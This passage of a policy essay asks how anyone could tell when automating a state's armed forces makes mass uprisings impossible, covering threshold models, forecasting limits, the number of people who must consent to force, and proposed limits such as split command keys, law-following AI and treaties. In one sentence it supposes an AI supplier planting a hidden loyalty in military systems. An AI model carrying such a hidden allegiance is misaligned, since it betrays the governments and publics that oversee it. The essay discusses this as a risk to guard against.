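In a hypothetical garrison of 100 soldiers, each soldier will refuse an order once a certain number of others have refused. These trigger numbers run from 0 to 99, with a different number for each soldier. The soldier with a trigger number of 0 refuses first, then the soldier with a 1, and so on until all 100 have refused. If the second soldier's number were 2 instead of 1, the first soldier would still refuse, but nobody else would, because each of them would need to see at least two refusals.

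The average trigger number is 49.5 in the first garrison and 49.51 in the second, but the model of the threshold gives very different results for the two. If all the soldiers defect and join the crowd, the threshold is 55%. If only 1% do, the uprising fails even without automation. Even a secret survey with only truthful answers could miss this difference if it left out one soldier.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that this extreme sensitivity comes partly from assuming that people follow their trigger numbers exactly. They assumed instead that a person's chance of acting rises smoothly as the number of others acting approaches the trigger number. With a small amount of randomness, each of the two soldiers waiting for two companions would have about a 45% chance of moving after seeing just one, so the mutiny would probably get past the gap.

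Adding this randomness removed most of the unpredictability, and the effect grew with the size of the group. The randomness could also start a revolt in a group where nobody was willing to go first. Macy and Evtushenko think this may help explain the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

This result implies that the general level of discontent in a large army may give forecasters a fair guide to what the army would do. They would still have to measure that discontent, and a government that reads its soldiers' messages is better placed to do so than the soldiers or the public. The ruler might therefore have a rough idea of where the threshold lies, while the people with most to lose from crossing it have none. His advantage would shrink if the soldiers knew he was reading their messages and guarded what they wrote.

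### How good are the forecasts?

Forecasting models usually avoid the problem of hidden opinions by using public facts, such as a country's type of government or its infant mortality. The best-known model of political instability, from 2010, used four variables and classified more than 80% of cases correctly two years ahead. It covered civil wars and the collapse of democracies as well as revolutions.

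*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the same model performed relatively poorly in more recent years, and that the Arab uprisings alone did not account for the decline. It concluded that the causes of instability change over time, which makes it harder to use the past to judge an automated state.

Unarmed uprisings seem especially hard to predict. *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?* (Chenoweth and Ulfelder, 2015) compared several theories of why they begin. Theories about political opportunity did best, while those about grievances and about the resources available to a movement had some value. Chenoweth and Ulfelder then combined the strongest variables to forecast uprisings in 2011 and 2012, with mixed results, which they took as a sign that people's choices matter more than such models allow. Machine learning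 has since improved forecasts of both armed and unarmed conflict, but forecasts of armed conflict remain better.

Indexes of state fragility did worse. *Predicting revolt* found that none had predicted the violence and regime changes of the Arab Spring. A simpler model based on research into protest did better, but the researchers who built it already knew which countries had erupted.

Even a good model is hard to use because uprisings are rare. Albrecht and Koehler (2020), in *Revolutionary mass uprisings in authoritarian regimes*, counted 79 in 165 autocracies since 1945, or about one a year. Suppose there are 80 autocracies in a given year and one is about to face such an uprising. A model that correctly classifies 80% of the countries about to face an uprising and 80% of those that aren't would probably flag the right one, but it would also flag about 16 of the other 79.

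Coups are probably no easier to forecast, since a few people plan them in secret. A working paper, *Business Cycles with Revolutions*, finds that revolutions and coups are more common in economic downturns, and that very democratic and very autocratic regimes face less risk than those in between, but its statistical model explains very little of what happens.

Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, are more hopeful. They object to treating political events as unpredictable and point out that researchers can collect and process far more information about social behaviour than before. Their optimism seems reasonable for questions like which countries will have large protests next month, where a forecaster can compare thousands of predictions with what happened.

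To locate the threshold, a forecaster would have to predict whether an uprising would succeed against forces more automated than any that have yet faced one, so there are no past cases to learn from. A model fitted to a century of data on human armies could estimate how many soldiers usually defect, but not how many would defect if a few thousand armed machines stood behind them.

### Do tipping points give warning?

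Ecologists and climate scientists have a similar problem with lakes and ice sheets, which can change abruptly after years of apparent stability. They look for *critical slowing down*, the tendency of some systems to recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point.

A simple model multiplies any disturbance by a number φ each month and then adds a new random shock. If φ is 0.5, half of a disturbance disappears within a month. If φ rises to 0.9, the same recovery takes more than six months, and the monthly readings have about four times the variance. In one experiment, ecologists gradually added predatory fish to an American lake and detected such signs more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

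The method often fails. A single large shock can tip a system that was recovering normally, with no warning signs to detect beforehand. If the shocks get bigger, the readings vary more, which produces a false alarm. The calculations also need long, frequent records, which governments can falsify or stop publishing.

Someone could apply the method to politics by counting protests each week and checking whether they take longer to die down after, say, a rise in bread prices. Kuran's theory gives a reason to expect little from this. In his diagrams, the jump in expected support needed to start a revolution shrinks from 50% to 15% while public opposition stays at zero, so no statistic based on visible protest would change. Surveillance would make the method even less useful if it removed the small protests that the calculation relies on.

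A more basic problem is that critical slowing down is a sign that a government is about to lose its stability, but a government that automates its forces past the threshold is becoming more stable, so protests against it should die down faster. An observer could look for that instead, but protests also die down faster when wages rise or when the government gives protesters what they want. It may therefore be hard to tell from the outside whether people have lost the ability to revolt or the desire to.

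Even a fall in repression is ambiguous. Kuran argues that the French and Iranian revolutions both gained strength after the government had eased repression. In Iran, the Shah had given the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians in military courts, partly to pre-empt pressure from President Jimmy Carter. An index that treated less repression as a sign of stability would have wrongly shown both governments becoming more secure.

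### Measuring people's influence

Another approach is to measure how much influence people still have. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they would track AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would track how much widely consumed content humans still create.

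Their political indicators include the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it, and how much democratic procedures still affect what governments do. They would also track the role of AI in the courts, policymaking and the security forces.

Of these indicators, AI's role in the security forces is the most directly relevant to the threshold, but "role" is too vague to be useful by itself. An army that uses AI to schedule maintenance for every lorry has given AI a large role but still depends on its soldiers as much as before. The economic indicators could also rise sharply in a country where human police still patrol every street. That rise would be good evidence of gradual disempowerment, but it wouldn't help much in judging whether an uprising could succeed.

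In May 2025, Raymond Douglas, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit and colleagues, listed the unsolved problems. Researchers have to decide which features of the world matter, find ways to measure them and forecast how they will change, while allowing for important things that are hard to measure. The measures should also make sense to governments, even though some governments may have an interest in reducing human influence.

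Douglas also warned about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people start aiming at it. The automation share is easy to manipulate. A government could employ an official to press "approve" on every decision a machine makes, then report an automation share of zero because a human had consented each time. The official might never have refused anything or had time to read the files.

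### How many people have to agree?

A better starting point is the smallest number of people who must agree before a ruler can use force against a crowd. Suppose it takes 2,000 soldiers to hold a square. Without machines, the ruler needs 2,000 people who will obey. If each person can operate ten armed machines, and each machine replaces one soldier, he needs 200. If the machines are autonomous and it takes two officers and an engineer to deploy them, he needs three.

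Going from 2,000 people to 200 leaves the automation share at zero, because an operator still has to agree to each shot. But the ruler now depends on only a tenth as many soldiers. Counting the people who have to agree would reveal this change.

The gap between that number and the number of people who could do the job is more informative than either number alone. Suppose each operator has a 95% chance of obeying, independently of the others. If the ruler needs 200 operators and has exactly 200, the chance that all of them obey is less than one in 28,000. If he has 400 trained operators and needs any 200, refusals will hardly matter.

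How quickly the ruler can replace people who refuse also matters. An operator with years of training has more influence than one whose job a stranger could learn in an afternoon. Another factor is how long the machines would keep working if everyone who maintains them walked out. Most uprisings end within three months, so a force that can run that long without its technicians depends on them less than one that would stop within two days.

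It would also help to know who those people are and who can overrule them. Three officers who answer to different institutions are a stronger check than three who owe their careers to the ruler. If someone else holds a password that bypasses all three, their agreement isn't needed.

Outsiders could learn some of this without knowing what any soldier privately thinks. Contracts and manuals often describe how many operators a system needs, laws set out who may authorise its use, and budgets show how many people the state trains. Much of this information will be secret, especially in dictatorships, and the official procedure may not be the real one. But a leaked document or a defecting officer could at least correct a wrong answer about command procedures.

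These quantities would show whether a country was moving toward the threshold or away from it. If the number of people who have to agree falls from 2,000 to three and nothing else changes, the country has moved closer, whatever its soldiers think of the government. The quantities would not locate the threshold itself, because whether an uprising succeeds would still depend on how many people refused.

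### Crossing it without noticing

Queen Anne refused to approve a bill in 1708, and no British monarch has refused one since. At some point since then, the monarch lost the practical power to refuse, but nobody can say when, because no monarch tried to and failed.

A related royal power did fail when a king tried to use it. In November 1834, William IV dismissed Lord Melbourne's government and brought in the Tories. They could not win a majority in the House of Commons, and by the following April the king had to take Melbourne back. He may have lost the power to choose his own government years earlier without finding out until this attempt failed.

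A population could lose the power to revolt in the same way. If a country has a 5% chance of a mass uprising in any year, there is a 60% chance that no uprising happens in the ten years after it crosses the threshold. Life might go on as before during those years, or improve. Anyone who warned that revolution had become impossible could not cite a failed revolution as evidence.

Even a failed uprising would be weak evidence that a country has crossed the threshold, since many uprisings fail anyway. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the country has crossed it. Suppose also that an uprising succeeds one time in three before the threshold, roughly the success rate of nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s, and never succeeds after it. One failure should raise the observer's estimate from 50% to 60%, and three failures should raise it to 77%. The estimate would pass 95% only after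 eight failures, and few populations would attempt that many uprisings.

An observer can learn more from how an uprising fails than from the fact that it failed. In January 2026, Iran's security forces used human gunmen to defeat a vast uprising, so its defeat provides little evidence about automation. If half of an army refused its orders and machines cleared the streets anyway, that would be much stronger evidence, because it would show that a level of defection that had often brought down governments was no longer enough.

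AI companies face a milder version of this problem when they test whether a model is dangerous. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes naming dangerous capabilities in advance and pairing each with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For help with weapons, the test might be whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Developers could use simpler tests most of the time, because a model that fails one would almost certainly fail the limit eval.

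Karnofsky's six proposed capabilities concern weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, cyberattacks and AI research. None concerns automating armies or government offices, partly because he considers only AI that works remotely through a computer, not AI with a physical presence.

Pairing hard tests with easy ones is still useful for locating the threshold, although the hardest test, an actual uprising, cannot be run safely. A parliament could run smaller tests, such as checking whether a payment really stops when the responsible official refuses to approve it, or whether police robots stay in their depot when their commander declines to send them out. Officials and commanders whose refusal has no effect on an ordinary day are unlikely to be able to stop anything in a crisis.

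A successful test is less reassuring. The robots may stay in the depot only because nobody thought the exercise important enough to override the commander's refusal. During an uprising, the ruler would have a strong reason to look for a way around it.

The ruler may not notice when the threshold is crossed either. As long as he still fears an uprising, the public will keep some of the benefits of being able to revolt, but only because he is mistaken about the danger. A successor who was better informed, or just more willing to take risks, could end those benefits.

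### Is there a threshold at all?

There may be no single threshold to find. David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, compares the process to the decline of kings and aristocrats. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he pointed out that the English aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution with land and political connections and could see what was happening, but still missed out on most of the new wealth. Kings who had once held absolute power became figureheads.

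Duvenaud expects the early stages to be pleasant for most people, as goods and services become cheaper and politicians use AI to represent voters better. He thinks competition will force whichever party is in office to take power away from the population, and he doesn't expect a single party to seize power and keep it. Voters would keep electing candidates who promised to keep humans in charge and then found that they could not.

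If he is right, looking for the day revolution becomes impossible may distract people from what they lose before then. For instance, the revolution constraint can stop binding while half of all uprisings would still succeed.

A country may also have several thresholds. It could have passed the point after which a march on the palace would fail but still be far from that point for a general strike. A distant province whose police are still human may be able to revolt after the capital no longer can.

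The gradual view and the idea of a threshold are easier to reconcile than they seem. In the model, the result flips at a precise level of automation, but only for someone who knows d. Suppose that an observer knows only that d is somewhere between 40% and 100%, with every value equally likely, and that defectors would join a crowd with a tenth of the state's strength. The observer's estimate of the uprising's chances then declines step by step:

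| Automation share | Estimated chance that the uprising succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 92% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 25% | 67% |
| 40% | 42% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 55% | 0% |

These chances are far higher than the historical record justifies, because the assumed range for d is generous. The shape of the decline is more useful than the numbers. The first 25 percentage points of automation reduce the chance of success by 25 points, and the next 25 reduce it by 50 points. A government could therefore automate a quarter of its forces, see little change in public behavior, and reasonably but wrongly conclude that automating another quarter would do no more harm than the first.

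## What limits could be set without knowing where the threshold lies?

A country that cannot locate the threshold can still decide to stop well short of it, much as engineers set a bridge's weight limit far below the load they expect to break it. Some lorries then take a longer road even though the bridge would have held them. Similarly, a country that limits the automation of its forces will lose soldiers in jobs that machines could have done, pay more in wages and perhaps have a weaker army.

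Where to stop automating then depends on what people are willing to give up. The observer in the earlier example knows only that between 40% and 100% of a state's human personnel would join an uprising. For that observer, the first percentage point of automation lowers the estimated chance of a successful uprising by about 0.75 points, but at 40% automation each further point lowers it by about 2.1. A country willing to lose one point of that chance for each point of automation should stop at about 13%, and one willing to lose two should stop at about 39%. Neither country has to know the threshold, though both could set the limit badly if their guess about defection is wrong.

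The usual argument for caution is that a later government can relax limits that prove too strict, but people may no longer have the power to tighten limits that prove too loose. However, a country that refused to automate might lose a war, which can also be irreversible. The argument is therefore strongest for limits that have little effect on national defence.

A limit must also last through a crisis. Most uprisings end within three months, so a limit that a ruler can lift quickly will be gone when people need it. A limit that takes years to undo is much safer. The Treaty of Versailles capped the German army at 100,000 men, and when Hitler openly broke the cap in 1935, he still needed years to build the army he wanted. Other governments had time to respond, although they made little use of it.

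### Dividing command

To prevent coups, Forethought proposes that no single person should control enough military AI to seize power. Orders would pass through several officers or need approval from several senior officials, perhaps with judges able to veto them. A handful of people could then still refuse an order, even after automation had replaced the thousands who once could. A legislature could write this rule into law, and engineers could build machines that won't move without, for example, three of five electronic keys.

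Suppose each of the five keyholders independently has a 30% chance of agreeing to use force against a peaceful crowd. The chance that at least three agree is about 16%. If the ruler replaces two of them with loyalists who always agree, he needs only one of the other three, and the chance rises to about 66%. The protection therefore depends heavily on who appoints the keyholders and who can dismiss them. The rule is also better suited to stopping coups than to protecting uprisings, because five officials who all fear the crowd can agree to attack it.

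Forethought also recommends that armies develop their AI with several independent companies. If one company had planted a hidden loyalty in its systems, the other companies' systems would not share it and might detect it. Procurement officials could enforce this requirement, but the safeguard would fail if all the companies built on the same underlying model.

Another drawback of buying from several suppliers is that it weakens each one's power to refuse. A government has to take a sole supplier's objections seriously, but if one of four suppliers refuses, it can buy from the other three.

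### Anthropic's refusal

Forethought considers contracts a promising way to share influence between governments and AI companies, partly because a contract could let a company veto dangerous uses of its AI. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 tested this idea.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

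On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. He threatened either to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain or to use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Three days later President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

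Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either use Anthropic had prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that is true, the restrictions would have constrained the Pentagon little, and the dispute was mainly about who gets to set them.

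Courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. It also found that the company did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which required an adversary.

In September the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld a separate ban by two votes to one. That ban rested on a broader law that covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now treat any contractor as a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions the government disliked, according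 to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to the request (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

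Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not preserve its limits on military AI. The California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes, so Anthropic can withhold Claude but cannot stop the Pentagon from getting the same capability elsewhere. The company also could not enforce its terms while the contract lasted, because it had no technical means to do so and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

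A refusal built into the model would be harder to ignore. Forethought lists technically enforced terms among the few safeguards a leader cannot remove alone. But the D.C. Circuit held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks amounted to manipulating the product. As long as that ruling stands, building in a limit gives the government legal grounds to exclude the supplier.

Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons might have been temporary anyway, since the company objected that Claude was not yet reliable enough. Reliable weapons would be far more useful to a ruler who wanted to put down an uprising, so the objection would disappear just as the danger to the public grew.

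There is also a democratic case against letting a supplier decide. Thayer (2026) objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the California decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. This is a good reason for a legislature to set the limits, though a weaker one for having no limits.

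### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

The legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when their employers tell them to break it. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which would be loyal to their employers but not restrained by law. Under their proposal, an illegal order could fail even if every human commander passed it on.

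A legislature could require this of any AI the government buys, and independent testers could try to make the systems break the law. Forethought suggests that developers also take a digital fingerprint of each model after training, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. Inspectors who kept a copy of the code could detect tampering but not prevent it, and a ruler might lock them out.

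A larger problem is that the orders soldiers refused when they helped uprisings were sometimes lawful. In 2024, Bangladesh's army commanders would not use gunfire to enforce a government curfew, but a machine trained to obey the law might have enforced it. In the United States, the Insurrection Act lets the president use troops against some kinds of domestic unrest. Law-following machines would protect well against a general who attempts a coup, but much less well against a government that stays within broad emergency powers.

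Courts may also later punish acts that the state treated as lawful. After German reunification, courts convicted East German border guards who had shot people trying to escape, although the guards had acted within East German law as the state applied it at the time. Human soldiers can refuse an order that seems wrong to them even if it is lawful, which a machine that follows only the law cannot do.

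A stricter rule could forbid armed machines from using lethal force against unarmed people, even where the law allows it. This would avoid difficult questions about emergency powers, but the machines would still have to judge who is armed in a crowd of thousands. The rule would also let them block streets and fire tear gas, which might be enough to defeat a protest.

Any built-in refusal gives power to whoever writes the rules, and how much depends on what the machine does when it refuses. If it only stays where it is, the rule-writers have a veto, but if it may also act against people it judges to be breaking the law, they have something closer to an army. A machine that only stays put is much safer, though a refusal at the wrong moment could still lose a battle. Publishing the rules and having a legislature approve them would reduce the rule-writers' power, but somebody would still have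 to turn a few pages of law into the behaviour of a machine.

### Keeping people in domestic forces

A legislature could instead require a minimum number of human police and soldiers for any use of force at home. It might, for example, ban armed machines from operating among the country's own people unless each has an operator on the spot. Many people could then still refuse orders, on grounds of conscience as well as law. The legislature could enforce the rule through the budget, and outsiders could check compliance fairly easily, since counting people is easier than inspecting software. A ruler who wanted to replace the police and soldiers would first have to obtain enough machines, which takes time unless the army already has them.

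However, the staff may approve an AI system's recommendations with little scrutiny. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they had often spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli army disputed this account of how it used the system.

The time officials spend on each decision determines how many of them a ruler needs. Suppose a system proposes 10,000 arrests a day. If an official must spend ten minutes on each, the government needs about 208 officials working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, it needs seven. A staffing rule should therefore require a minimum time per decision as well as a human signature.

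Inspectors could also test whether officials are paying attention. Airports do this by inserting images of fake weapons into the pictures that their X-ray screeners examine. An inspector could mix fake proposals for plainly unlawful arrests with the real ones and count how many the officials reject. Officials who fail the test are clearly not a safeguard, though even those who pass might give in to pressure during an uprising.

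Limits on automated force at home should weaken a country militarily less than limits on its use abroad, because keeping riot police human gives a foreign army no advantage on the battlefield. The United States could use autonomous drones in the Pacific and still require human police in Chicago, though it would spend more on wages and policing would be slower. This argument seems right for police work in a country with secure borders.

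The case for banning armed machines inside a country's borders is weaker for a country that expects an invasion. Ukraine uses its ground robots largely on its own territory, and such a ban would have helped Russia. The rule would have to depend on whom the machines may attack instead of where they are. But a rule like that would allow attacks on terrorists and foreign agents, and rulers who face a revolt often describe the protesters that way.

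A ruler can also use machines bought for foreign wars at home. Suppose a country's domestic forces are entirely human, and its army has autonomous machines of equal strength for use abroad. In the example with unknown defection, an uprising against the domestic forces alone has about a 92% chance of success. If the ruler brings the machines home, the state's strength doubles, its automation share rises from zero to 50%, and the uprising's chance of success falls to about 8%.

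Software could prevent the machines from operating at home, but it is easy to change. The Chinese drone maker DJI built no-fly zones into its products for years, then in January 2025 replaced most of those in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss. Keeping the machines at overseas bases, with a separate service in charge of their ammunition, would be harder to undo, but a determined government could probably bring them back within weeks, which is soon enough to matter in many uprisings. A limit on domestic use therefore requires a government to give up relatively little, but it protects the public much less than not having the machines at all.

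### Treaties and the rival problem

If one country gave up autonomous weapons entirely, its rivals might gain an advantage. A treaty could reduce this problem by limiting all the countries at once.

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, under a convention on conventional weapons that 128 countries have ratified. At a Geneva conference that ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on new rules. A group of government experts will now draft a text and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

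Most governments want to go further. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement and about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). But the convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia. Their departure is good evidence for the objection about rivals, since they had accepted the limit for years and gave it up once they thought they might have to fight.

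A treaty might also do little to protect people from their own government. The convention's amended text excludes riots and other internal disturbances that fall short of armed conflict, so a new protocol might not cover machines used against a crowd. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar gap, since it prohibits tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it against rioters. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A ban that covered production as well as use in war would also keep those weapons away from police.

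Verifying limits on military AI would be difficult. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors enforced a nuclear treaty by measuring neutrons from warheads, because a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, looked the same from outside as a permitted one. Inspectors have no comparable measurement for AI. A drone that needs an operator's approval to fire may be physically identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could remove that requirement after the inspectors had left.

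The two leading AI powers have made a much looser commitment. Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

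Both accounts come from the American side, one from a television interview and the other from a press conference. The White House had not answered a request for more detail when Frudd published the report. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

President Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower but firmer agreement in November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting.

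The United States could set stricter limits in law without waiting for China. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress has not passed them, Frudd reports.

Bessent's wording would also barely constrain a ruler at home. It covers military decisions, which may not include policing, and it requires only that a human be involved. A president who personally ordered autonomous machines to clear a square would meet that requirement even if nobody else had to agree.
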